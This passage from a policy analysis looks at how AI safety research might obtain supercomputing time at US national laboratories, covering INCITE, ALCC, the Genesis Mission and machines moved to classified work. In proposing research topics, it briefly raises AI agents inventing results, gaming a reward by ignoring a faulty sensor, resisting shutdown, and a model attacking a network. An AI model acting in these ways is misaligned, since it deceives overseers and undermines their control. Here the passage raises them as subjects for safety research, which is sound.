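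Many safety projects would struggle to meet INCITE's criteria, since most agent experiments are too small to need one of the world's largest computers. INCITE lists only two of the 65 projects under computer science: AuroraGPT and a JPMorgan Chase study of quantum algorithms. A safety proposal would probably fall in the same category, so it would have few recent winners to use as examples. The proposal with the best chance would be for a single large experiment, such as training many versions of a model from scratch to see when a particular failure first appears.

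ALCC looks more promising for safety researchers. Its reviewers consider a project's scientific merit, its relevance to the Department of Energy's mission, and whether it would bring new people to high-performance computing. Safety researchers should do well on the last criterion because few of them use the laboratories' machines. They should also do reasonably well on merit if they study measurable failures.

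It can be hard for AI safety projects to meet ALCC's requirement that they fit the Department of Energy's mission. A project testing whether AI agents invent results when they run fusion simulations would fit very well. So would one testing whether a model reveals nuclear secrets, although the classified parts would have to happen elsewhere. A project to make chatbots less deceptive in general would fit poorly, even if it mattered more. Safety researchers who relied on ALCC would therefore have a strong incentive to study the department's own uses of AI. Some of that work would be valuable, but reserving computing time for safety would be more useful if it also supported research that the existing criteria don't reward.

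### The early-career reservation

Since 2022, INCITE has reserved 10 percent of its allocatable time for researchers who completed their doctorates within the last ten years and haven't led an INCITE project before. Fourteen of the 75 awards for 2026 came through this early-career track.

If the early-career track received exactly 10 percent, its winners shared about 6.8 million node-hours, or roughly 490,000 each, about half the average for the other projects. INCITE's list of awards doesn't mark the early-career projects, so an outsider can't easily check whether they received their full share. A reservation for AI safety should probably come with a public count of hours promised, awarded and used, since otherwise it could shrink without anyone noticing.

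According to INCITE's announcement, the INCITE committee made the commitment. The Argonne and Oak Ridge computing facilities run the programme together, and the policy overview in INCITE (2024) lists an INCITE Management Committee. Public descriptions of the track don't cite any law, so the managers could presumably end the track by leaving it out of the next call for proposals, perhaps after consulting the Office of Science.

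Senior scientists have little reason to oppose reserving hours for early-career researchers, who work in the same fields and many of whom are their former students or junior colleagues. The reservation changes who leads some projects without taking much away from physics or chemistry. A reservation for AI safety would move hours out of those fields altogether, so fewer existing users would support it.

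INCITE started as a reserved share of the DOE Office of Science's high-end computing. In 2004 the office set aside 10 percent for the wider scientific community, including companies, and didn't require applicants to have department funding. The office's director made the final decisions after peer review. The office later planned to give INCITE at least 80 percent of the time on the new machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne.

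By March 2009, INCITE's planned share of computing time was 60 to 85 percent, according to a presentation by the DOE Office of Science (2009). INCITE now gets up to 60 percent. ALCC's share in 2009 was between 5 and 30 percent, and the associate director in charge of scientific computing set the exact figure after hearing from the facility directors. ALCC's minimum share has since risen to 10 percent.

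A reservation can evidently grow a lot and last for more than twenty years without an obvious legal guarantee. Almost any scientist could hope to benefit from INCITE, an advantage that a reservation for safety research would lack. The changing percentages also suggest that officials think they can adjust these shares, so a promise of 5 percent for safety might later become "up to 5 percent".

### Losing hours by starting slowly

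In 2026 the DOE Office of Science introduced a rule for taking back ALCC hours from projects that fall behind, so that machine time doesn't go unused. Its *Allocation Reduction Information* sets two dates for the reductions. On November 1, 2026, a project that had used less than 10 percent of its award would lose 25 percent of its unused hours, and one that had used between 10 and 25 percent would lose 15 percent. On March 1, 2027, a project that has used less than 25 percent of its award will lose 50 percent of its unused hours, and one that has used between 25 and 50 percent will lose 25 percent.

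The rule poses no problem for a project that works at a steady pace, which will have used a third of its hours by November and two thirds by March. It is much harder on a new safety programme that spends its first few months hiring people and adapting code.

Suppose such a programme receives 1 million node-hours on July 1. It uses 50,000 by November and another 100,000 by March.

| Date | Total used | Hours taken back | Hours still available |
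|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| November 1 | 50,000 | 237,500 | 712,500 |
| March 1 | 150,000 | 306,250 | 306,250 |

The programme has lost about 544,000 node-hours, more than half of its award. If the team is now ready to use 200,000 a month, the remaining hours will last about six weeks. Without the rule, it could have used 800,000 from March through June and finished the year with only 50,000 left.

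A team can ask for an exemption from a cut, and the Office of Science considers each request individually. The office sends its reminder two weeks before the cut and wants the request in writing one week before it, so a team that waits for the reminder has only a week to make its case.

A team could also avoid the cut by running unnecessary experiments. This would be especially easy with AI agents, because the team could tell them to keep going whether or not the results were improving. The team would keep its hours, but the research might not benefit much.

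Projects in every field commonly start slowly. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives figures for GPU projects on Perlmutter in 2024. On April 1, 27 percent were on pace to use at least 90 percent of their initial awards by the end of the year, another 7 percent had already used that much, and the remaining two thirds were behind. By October 1, about 36 percent were still behind, while 24 percent had run out or nearly run out. Moving hours between these groups clearly makes sense for the center as a whole.

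NERSC's rules would be more lenient than ALCC's for a safety programme. NERSC calculates its cuts from the quarterly usage that each team estimated in its proposal, so a team that expects to start slowly can allow for that in its estimates. NERSC also exempts projects from cuts for their first 60 days.

The two systems also differ in where recovered hours go. ALCC returns them to its general supply and gives them to other projects on any subject. NERSC returns most of them to the programme office that awarded them, and the office's managers can give them to another of its projects. If a safety pool followed the NERSC model, hours recovered from a slow interpretability project could go to a team running evaluations. Under ALCC's rule, they could go to a combustion simulation, which would reduce the safety share without anyone having decided to reduce it.

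A rule reserving a pool of hours for AI safety would therefore need to cover unused hours as well as deliberate transfers. It could let other scientists borrow idle nodes, which would keep the machine busy, as long as the safety pool got the same number of hours back later. But a pool that lent out most of its hours every year would be hard to justify.

### When an emergency needs the machines

ALCC's stated purposes include responding to national emergencies. In an early example from the 2009 presentation, the Army Corps of Engineers received computing time to calculate storm surges after Hurricane Katrina.

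In March 2020 the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM organised the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. National laboratories, universities, NASA and technology companies volunteered time on their computers. Researchers sent proposals to a single website, experts reviewed them, and the consortium matched the successful ones with suitable machines. More than 100 projects received time, for work such as searching for drugs and modelling how the virus spreads.

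The consortium didn't build new supercomputers, so any time a laboratory gave to COVID-19 research was unavailable to other users. A facility can make room for urgent work without cancelling awards if it has enough uncommitted time. On Frontier today, ALCC and discretionary time total about 27 million node-hours a year, or 40 percent of the machine's time. Not all of it would be free at any given moment, but managers can redirect it far more easily than INCITE time that scientists have already planned their year around.

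The quickest way to reserve time for AI safety research would be to take it from discretionary time, because a facility director could probably arrange that alone. But in an emergency the director would also turn to discretionary time, and safety research would have trouble competing with vaccine research. Awards to named projects for a fixed period would be safer than a general promise of hours, since to reclaim the time the director would have to take it from people already using it.

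In 2021 a White House science council published a plan to make the emergency arrangement permanent. Its National Strategic Computing Reserve would have been a network of computers and experts that the government could call on in a crisis. The reserve doesn't appear to have become a standing programme. Organisations that volunteered computer time during a pandemic had less reason to promise it indefinitely for emergencies that might never happen, and a permanent reserve would have needed staff and a budget between crises.

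A serious AI incident might count as a national emergency, and ALCC could then supply computing to investigate it. For example, researchers might need to run thousands of copies of an open-weight model to find out why it had attacked a computer network. That could be a good use of emergency time, but it would come after the damage, and the researchers would need to have developed their methods beforehand.

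## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has an ongoing claim on the laboratories' computers, unlike emergencies, which are occasional. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and officials have since adopted the goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. Reserving computing for AI safety would require either taking hours that Genesis could otherwise use or persuading its leaders to make safety part of the programme.

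### What the executive order requires

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the secretary of energy to build an American Science and Security Platform that combines computers, AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories. A fusion team, for example, might train a model on decades of experiments and then have AI agents use it to plan the next one. The national laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial clouds are to provide the computing.

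The order gave the secretary 90 days, until February 22, 2026, to identify the federal computers available for Genesis and any that companies could offer, and 270 days, until August 21, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge. The department unveiled a platform during the first year, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

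The executive order's first deadline was for listing existing computers. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an executive order can't provide new funding or legal authority. Genesis therefore started with machines that already had users. The order also makes the secretary responsible for putting all the department resources used for Genesis on one secure platform. If a laboratory had promised safety researchers 5 percent of a machine that was later added to the platform, those researchers might have to pass the platform's vetting and compete with its priorities.

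The secretary sets priorities within the department, and the president's science adviser leads the programme across the government. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs Genesis day to day. He also oversees the Office of Science, so he is the official best placed to reserve time on Frontier for safety research and the one who most needs Genesis to succeed.

The order contains no clause on AI safety. The closest one requires the secretary to run the platform in a way that "meets security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Another calls for strict vetting of users. These clauses should help to keep out spies and hackers, but they don't require anyone to test whether the platform's AI agents behave as intended, even though those agents are meant to test hypotheses and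 automate research. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's capabilities, users, discoveries and partnerships, but need not cover failures or incidents.

Officials could still add safety to the list of Genesis challenges without a new order. Other agencies can propose challenges, and the secretary must review the list every year in consultation with the science adviser.

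### Machines shared with companies

The table gives the sizes and dates of the five new machines that matter most for Genesis. For every machine except Lux, these come from plans announced in 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main partners | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | 3.5 million node-hours a year (about 400 nodes) | Opened November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | About 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | 2026 |
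| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | No firm date |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Successor to Perlmutter | Late 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | Successor to Frontier | 2028 |

Doudna and Discovery are fairly conventional purchases, in which the department pays a manufacturer for a machine and a computing center runs it for scientists. The department will probably allocate time on both machines much as it does on Perlmutter and Frontier.

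Lux, Equinox and Solstice come from a newer kind of partnership, in which companies supply much of the hardware and capital, a laboratory provides the site, and both share the computing. AMD gets about half of the hours on Lux and presumably also values having a national laboratory test and publicise its processors. The division of time on Solstice does not appear to be public.

This arrangement changes who can promise time to safety researchers. On Frontier, the department could promise 5 percent of the hours by itself. On Lux, it controls only the Genesis half, about 1.75 million node-hours a year. Promising 5 percent of the whole machine, or 175,000 node-hours, would take 10 percent of that half unless AMD agreed to contribute. On Solstice, 5 percent would be 5,000 GPUs, ten times as many as on Equinox, but the department may not control enough of the machine to offer that.

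Partnerships could also make a promise of computing time for AI safety more durable. A company's share of a machine presumably rests on a signed agreement, so a new official can't simply give those hours to someone else. If the department and its partners wrote a safety share into the same agreement, that share would have similar protection for as long as the agreement lasted. This would be easiest before signing, when the department still has something to bargain with.

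The Genesis partners include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop reports that the partners have committed a combined $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other support. That figure presumably uses the companies' own prices, so it may overstate what the department would have paid. Gil expects Genesis to depend heavily on technology companies' large AI supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

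Free tokens could cover the cost of the AI agents, which node-hours can't. The roughly $2.6 million a year needed for 320 week-long alignment experiments is about 0.1 percent of the partners' commitments. But the companies can choose which models to offer and on what terms. A team looking for dangerous behaviour in a company's model would depend on that company for access, and the company might be slow to renew it after an embarrassing result.

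### The challenges and the projects

Genesis is organised around a list of scientific challenges. The department published the first 26 on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). They include fusion power, critical minerals, quantum computing, particle accelerators and the electricity grid. At least six concern nuclear deterrence or nuclear threats.

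None of the 26 challenge titles in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about the safety of AI systems. The word "safety" appears in one title, about the nuclear weapons complex. A few of the descriptions mention precautions. For example, the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, calls for "explainable" AI and for people to stay involved in decisions.

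Other challenges raise safety questions without treating them as research topics. In one, the department plans to use Equinox to train a model on more than 30 years of nuclear waste processing data. The model would predict how a process that works in a laboratory will behave in a full-scale plant. Engineers would need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and would need good evidence before letting an AI agent act on its predictions.

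Adding a safety challenge would lengthen an already long list. IFP, a science policy think tank, complains that the department has 26 goals while the Manhattan Project had one, and wants it to define its aims more concretely. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) later added more challenges and commitments from more than 15 agencies, including the Defense Department, in July 2026.

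The department issued its first large call for proposals in March 2026. The call drew the largest response of any funding opportunity in the department's history, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The deadline for most applicants was May 1, and the department named 278 winners on July 22, less than three months later, whereas INCITE takes about five months. Universities led 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four.

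Most winners received Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The department will decide after about six months whether each is eligible for more funding. It estimated that Phase II awards would be worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, but the largest project it chose in July, on nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over the same period. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) warns that only a small fraction of Phase I teams will advance and that the other projects will end.

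In October the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I awards. These brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

None of the 12 large projects is about AI safety, judging by the descriptions in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). The closest is AI4HPC at Argonne, which will use AI to write, speed up and verify scientific software. Checking that AI-written code is correct is useful for safety, but the project's purpose is better software for supercomputers. A project led by Lawrence Berkeley will develop AI that helps design and run particle accelerators across several laboratories. The accelerators' operators will have to decide how far to trust an AI system with expensive equipment, which could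 make them good partners for a safety team.

The publicized July projects look similar. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* mentions work on rare earth elements, nuclear fuel, space weather and "Safely Storing Nuclear Waste with Advanced 3D Models". Some of the smaller projects may include research on the reliability of AI models. Every Phase I team must measure whether AI improves its research, but a team can show that an AI system is useful without learning how it fails.

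### How a Genesis project gets computing

Winners of a Genesis award can use the platform's AI agents, companies' models, and supercomputers at the laboratories and partner facilities. A safety team could therefore get funding and computing through one award, where it would otherwise need to win a grant from one programme and node-hours from another.

The department considers computing when it chooses projects. The application form has a section for the computing a team needs, and in April 2026 the department added "availability of computational resources" to the factors officials can weigh alongside reviewers' scores. Officials can therefore reject a good project because too little computing time is available. They could also favour projects that need little computing, which would help many evaluation and interpretability projects.

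The department has not announced how many hours the 297 projects will share. Even 20,000 node-hours each would come to about 6 million, nearly twice a 5 percent safety reservation on Frontier. If Lux and Equinox can't meet this demand, Genesis teams will probably seek ALCC and discretionary time on the older machines.

The team rules would exclude some obvious safety collaborations. A Phase I team needs partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities and nonprofits combined. A university and an independent safety institute would count as one group, so they would need a laboratory or company to join them. A Phase II team must have both a laboratory and a company. Companies generally have to cover at least 20 percent of their own research costs.

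A company partner could give researchers access to models that outsiders can't normally study. But it would also have a say in the research plan, and the team might avoid questions that could embarrass the company. A laboratory that reserves computing for safety research could instead accept independent researchers without a company partner and bring in companies only when a project needs them.

### Whether Genesis took money from other research

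insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the department announced more than $320 million for the programme in December 2025, drawing on that year's tax law and other department funds. Genesis therefore began without a large new appropriation. The package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001, so at least part of Genesis continued existing work under a new name.

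The $293.76 million for the March call came from "prior and current fiscal year funds", which Congress had already provided. The Department of Energy's Office of Science issued the call jointly with the department's offices responsible for nuclear power, the grid, waste cleanup and other fields.

Scientists had worried about such a shift from the start. When the department created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in November 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that it would take parts of the Office of Science. In March 2026 the department announced it would merge its nuclear physics and high energy physics divisions, and physicists interviewed at the time expected to lose money to Genesis.

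Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, wrote that the department was moving nearly 10 percent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget to Genesis. This is the most specific claim about the shift, but it is a second-hand account on a website that helps people find grants and sells services to applicants. The article dates the announcement to March 4, almost two weeks before the department issued its call.

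Ten percent of the budget would be about $840 million. The December and March packages total about $614 million, or a little over 7 percent, and part of that came from other offices or earlier years. The announced packages therefore don't account for a shift of nearly 10 percent. The department could have moved more money internally without announcing it, so the claim may still be right.

A second Granted AI article, *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, claims that nuclear physics research grants had fallen 18 percent, that Genesis would take another 10 percent, and that the money for renewing grants would then fall about a third short.

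The effect on renewals could be even larger if those two cuts were real. Together they would leave 74 percent of the original money. Suppose grants last three years and a third expire each year. Continuing grants would take 67 percent of the original money, leaving 7 percent for renewals that would normally need 33 percent. Only about one in five expiring grants could be renewed. The actual result would depend on how much the department had paid in advance and whether it trimmed existing grants, but researchers due for renewal have the most to lose from a sudden change in priorities.

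In an interview published on November 20, 2026, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). As the official in charge, he has a reason to deny the diversion, but he also knows far more about the department's accounts than a grants website shows.

Some evidence supports Gil. Several Genesis awards pay for the kinds of physics that critics say are losing money. One of the October projects, led by MIT, will use AI in calculations about fundamental particles, and another will help to operate a rare isotope separator, a device that nuclear physicists use to study unstable atoms. If the department moved money from nuclear physics grants to nuclear physicists who use AI, Gil could reasonably say that the money stayed in physics. Critics could also reasonably call that a diversion, and physicists who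 have no use for AI in their work would still be worse off.

The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 gives more support to the critics. The department asked Congress for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of $1.1 billion, and called AI, particularly Genesis, a primary focus of the remaining funding. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request would cut biological and environmental research by 54 percent and nuclear physics by 9 percent. Much of the remaining work on climate and environmental models would focus on AI and Genesis. The request also proposed consolidating some core computing research to invest more in AI, quantum science and supercomputers.

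But Congress doesn't have to accept a request, and this one doesn't show what happened to the 2026 money. Comparing each division's actual grant spending in 2025 and 2026 would provide much better evidence.

If the critics are right, officials can move hundreds of millions of dollars toward a priority within months, without a new law. They could fund a reservation for safety research the same way, but their successors could remove the money just as quickly. If Gil is right, Genesis has grown without taking much from other fields, and safety researchers would have a better chance of joining it without antagonizing physicists.

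### The 2027 budget

The department asked for $1.2 billion for its new AI and quantum office in 2027. The money would help operate Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrade the laboratories' infrastructure to support them, and pay for quantum computing research. Evidently these machines would be expensive for the government even with companies supplying much of the hardware.

The department planned to take the $1.2 billion from money that Congress had approved under President Biden for hydrogen energy projects. Zhang notes that the amount did not count toward the department's total request because it would come from an existing appropriation.

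Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would instead cap spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The two figures may not cover exactly the same activities, but the cap is less than 40 percent of what the department requested for the AI and quantum office alone.

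As of late November, Congress had not passed the final 2027 budget. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a continuing resolution that would expire at midnight on December 11. Congress was to return with less than two weeks left to reach a compromise.

The people running Genesis already consider it short of money. In April, the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said it needed "a lot more" funding (FedScoop, *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). In November, Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the programme's impact, though he welcomed the progress so far.

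Existing projects will soon add to the pressure. If a tenth of the Phase I teams advance, about 28 projects will each need $2 million to $5 million a year. Together they would cost $56 million to $140 million a year, or 12 to 30 percent of the Senate's proposed ceiling, not counting the 12 large projects the department announced in October or any new ones.

Cuts at other agencies could also bring Genesis more applicants. The president's 2027 budget would reduce the National Science Foundation's funding by 55 percent. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) that he welcomed the Genesis challenges but worried about that cut. If it went through, many academic researchers would need other funding, and Genesis would be an obvious source.

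A ceiling on Genesis spending gives other sciences some protection, but it makes adding a safety programme harder because, once spending reached the limit, money for safety would have to come from another project. Congress could similarly protect safety research by setting a minimum for it. Five percent of the Senate's ceiling would be about $23 million a year, while buying the equivalent of 5 percent of Frontier commercially would cost roughly $13 million.

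### Competing with Genesis or joining it

A safety reservation outside Genesis would struggle to compete for computing hours. Liu reports that Gil has been particularly vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, so he would be reluctant to give up time on the ones it has. Genesis can also offer members of Congress demonstrations in fusion, medicine and energy. A safety team's best result might be evidence that a widely used model is less reliable than people thought, which is valuable but harder to celebrate.

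Gil doesn't seem to see AI risk as a reason to change the programme. According to Broadband Breakfast, he acknowledged in February that many people in the AI community worry about rapidly scaling AI systems, but he expected progress in fusion or quantum computing to win them over. The article is a brief account of one talk, and he may take safety more seriously in private, but he would probably give little support to a proposal to slow Genesis for safety reasons.

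Joining Genesis looks easier. The department plans another call for proposals in fiscal 2027 with updated topics, which could include the reliability of AI agents in scientific research. A team might give an agent control of a simulated accelerator, reward it for producing a strong particle beam, and check whether it raises its score by ignoring a faulty sensor. The team could then try to train the behaviour out and test the improved agent on a different accelerator. Scientists on existing Genesis projects would have a reason to support the research because they could use the results directly.

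NIST, which runs the government's AI testing center, could help through its existing agreement with the Office of Science. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, could propose a safety challenge through the council that coordinates science policy across agencies. The testing center's staff would bring experience that most laboratory scientists lack.

But a Genesis challenge would be a poor substitute for reserved computing. A Phase II award of the usual size would provide at most about $5 million a year, plus an unspecified amount of computing. Officials could drop the challenge at the next annual review, and most Phase I projects will end after nine months. The department would also tend to choose safety projects that made scientific AI more productive. Research on whether a chatbot deceives its users, or whether an AI agent would resist being shut down, might not qualify unless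 applicants could connect it to a scientific challenge.

Safety researchers would probably do best to join Genesis but ask for a guaranteed share of the platform's hours that isn't tied to any one challenge. A safety topic in the 2027 call could produce the first projects and show how much computing they use. The department could then write a share for safety into its agreements with partners, starting with any machine whose terms are still open, and have independent reviewers choose the projects. Until it did, safety researchers would have to compete for hours in every round.

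## Machines moved to classified work

Researchers who lose supercomputer hours to Genesis can compete for time again the next year, but a machine that moves to a classified network probably won't come back. Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore moved in 2013, and Venado at Los Alamos moved in 2025. Livermore decided that El Capitan, its current flagship, would do classified work before the machine arrived. Researchers doing unclassified work got very different amounts of warning in the three cases.

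### Sequoia

Sequoia, an IBM machine, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2012, with a peak speed of 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations a second. During its first year it ran unclassified work. Livermore scientists used all of its nearly 1.6 million processor cores to simulate lasers striking plasma, a Los Alamos team studied turbulence, and Livermore and IBM modelled the electrical signals in a human heart. In April 2013 NNSA announced that Sequoia had completed its move to classified work and now served only the weapons simulation programme (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*).

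The open period was mainly a trial run that let NNSA researchers and IBM fix bugs before weapons designers relied on the machine. NNSA had bought Sequoia for the weapons programme, so it needed nobody else's consent to move it to classified work. Johnston mentions no notice period, but the move probably surprised few people, since most of the early users worked at the weapons laboratories and presumably knew the schedule. The heart project continued on Vulcan, a smaller open machine of the same design, so at least one team could keep its software.

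### Venado

Venado's users had less reason to expect a move. *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024), which announced the machine's opening in April, presented it as serving both national security and basic science and did not mention classified work. Laskey (2024), in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Unveils Venado Supercomputer*, quoted a laboratory manager who called Venado "an institutional resource" and expected it to be fully working by early summer.

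In July the laboratory's computing manager, Jim Lujan, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) that one goal of buying Venado was to move "a portion of the system" to classified research at some point in its life. The laboratory had no timeline for the move. It didn't intend to run OpenAI's models on Venado, and it expected separate Nvidia hardware that October for classified AI work.

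Six months later the plan had changed. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. The move was under way by May 1. Open users therefore had about three months' public notice, though laboratory staff may have heard earlier. Public accounts don't name the official who made the decision, but NNSA presumably had to agree.

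Mark Chadwick, an associate director at Los Alamos, said in the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) that the laboratory had always planned to move Venado and that the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". Lujan's earlier remarks partly support him. Lujan had spoken of moving "a portion" of the machine at an unspecified date, but as far as outsiders can tell, all of it moved within about a year of its opening.

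One project on Venado at the time, led by Danny Perez, was building machine-learning models of how atoms interact. The team ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and could produce a new model within 24 hours, compared with weeks on other machines. It was working with a materials institute in Germany, whose staff would be very unlikely to get access to an American classified network. Chadwick said the laboratory would continue this kind of work with its partners but didn't say on which computer.

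In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it planned to install another AI machine, for basic research, in 2026. Two months later it announced an open machine, Vision, for 2027. By July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected full deployment of Vision and a classified counterpart in 2027 and 2028. If Vision is the replacement planned for 2026, open researchers will have used Venado for about a year and then waited two to three years for its replacement.

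Venado's funding makes the case more worrying for anyone planning a safety reservation. Galen Shipman, a computer scientist at the laboratory, told Nextgov/FCW that the weapons programme and the laboratory's science side had jointly invested in the machine. Paying part of the cost evidently didn't give open science a veto over the move to classified work. A safety programme that helped to buy a machine would want its share of the hours, and the earliest date that share could end, set out in writing.

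### El Capitan and its smaller sibling

Livermore gave open researchers much more warning about El Capitan. It announced the machine in 2019 and first mentioned an unclassified companion, Tuolumne, in 2021, about three years before El Capitan began operating. Bronis de Supinski, the chief technology officer of Livermore's computing center, expected El Capitan to work "nearly exclusively" on the nuclear stockpile while Tuolumne contributed to a wider range of science, according to Data Center Dynamics. As a result, El Capitan never had long-term open users who would later have to leave.

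*Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025) gives peak speeds of 2.79 exaflops for El Capitan and 0.288 exaflops (288 petaflops) for Tuolumne, its unclassified counterpart. Livermore also bought unclassified counterparts for its two previous weapons machines.

| Weapons machine | Peak (petaflops) | Open sibling | Peak (petaflops) | Sibling's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 20 | Vulcan | 5 | 25% |
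| Sierra | 125 | Lassen | 23 | 18% |
| El Capitan | 2,790 | Tuolumne | 288 | 10% |

Over three generations, the open machine became about 58 times faster and the weapons machine about 140 times faster. Open researchers at Livermore have far more computing than they did in 2013, but a much smaller share of the total. The same could happen to a safety programme that accepted a promise of "a companion machine" without specifying its size.

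A sibling of El Capitan is still probably the best precedent at the weapons laboratories for a separate safety machine. There is no sign that Livermore has moved any of the three siblings to classified work. Tuolumne, at about a tenth of El Capitan, also provides a lot of computing. Frontier's peak is about 2 exaflops, so 5 percent of it would be roughly 100 petaflops, or a third of Tuolumne.

The arrangement lasts partly because the weapons programme benefits from it. The same staff can run both machines, and researchers can develop methods on the open one that later help weapons designers. Techniques from the heart simulation, for example, were useful for Sequoia's national security work. Safety researchers would need to offer a comparable benefit, such as tests of the AI agents that weapons designers want to use.

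But Tuolumne belongs to a weapons laboratory, and outsiders can't apply for time on it through INCITE as they can on Frontier. It is also used for other work, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Available Resources* lists it among the machines for designing drugs against emerging biological threats. Only NNSA policy seems to keep Tuolumne unclassified. It has the same design as El Capitan, so moving it to classified work would be a fairly easy way to add 10 percent to Livermore's classified computing.

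In August 2024 the Defense Department and NNSA opened a biodefense supercomputer at Livermore with the same architecture as El Capitan. A Defense Department programme for chemical and biological defense paid for it, and the two agencies intended to give access to other agencies, allies, universities and companies, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Introduces New Supercomputer Focused on Biodefense Capabilities*. An AI safety agency could similarly pay a laboratory to add a machine to a larger order.

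Paying for the machine would give the agency a strong say in how it is used. Darryl Colvin, a defense official, said of the biodefense system that the department would "optimize around the things that are most important to the commanders on the ground" (MeriTalk). The obstacle is cost. If price scales with size, a machine a tenth as large as the $600 million Frontier would cost about $60 million, or six years of the government testing center's budget, excluding electricity and staff.

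### Why machines rarely come back

Neither Sequoia nor Venado appears to have returned to open research. A computer that has processed classified data may still contain it, so staff would have to wipe or destroy the drives, deal with any other parts that retain data, and convince security officials that nothing sensitive remained. In El Capitan, a more recent machine, each chassis has a storage module with 18 solid-state drives, so staff would have to work through the entire machine to clean it.

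Supercomputers also age quickly. If the weapons programme took a machine after one year of open use and needed it for another four, the machine would be close to retirement by the end. The laboratory could then put the money for cleaning it toward a new one.

The people involved have little reason to reverse the move. Weapons designers adapt their software and schedules to a machine once they have it, and three laboratories would have to agree to give up Venado. Researchers doing unclassified work will have found other computers or dropped their projects, so few will still be asking for the machine back.

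A rule protecting safety computing would therefore have to take effect before a machine moved to classified work. It could require a year's notice and equivalent hours on another open machine from the day of the move. Los Alamos could still have moved Venado under such a rule, but only after finding time on another open machine for Perez's team and the other open users.

### Defense money and the next machines

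Genesis gives national security programs more reasons to want AI computing. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would use AI to schedule and steer experiments at a Los Alamos facility that takes X-ray movies of imploding mock materials. Another would speed up the handoff from weapons designers to the people who build the weapons.

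In July 2026 the White House added a challenge in which NNSA and the Defense Department will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. A week after the Genesis order, NNSA had already asked AI developers how to bring their technology into its critical operations, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025).

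Skinner (2026) reports that the Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million of its own money to Genesis challenges in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is almost three times the Senate draft's ceiling on the Energy Department's Genesis spending, but the two amounts may cover different kinds of work. The defense money for 2027 also depends on Congress.

Only part of the defense money is clearly for computing at a national laboratory. The Digital Biosecurity Forge (DB-FORGE) is a high-performance computing system that the department is developing with Livermore. It will get $30 million in 2026 and a planned $150 million in 2027, or about 12 percent of that year's total. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative* describes DB-FORGE's purpose as research in biotechnology, human health and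 biosecurity. The department will also contribute decades of aeronautical, acoustic and sensor data to Genesis.

This spending could ease the pressure on other users, because a department that pays for its own system needs fewer hours on other people's machines. The new system will still take up power, floor space and specialist staff time. Livermore probably isn't short of power yet, since it raised its supply from 45 to 85 megawatts to run two machines of El Capitan's class at once.

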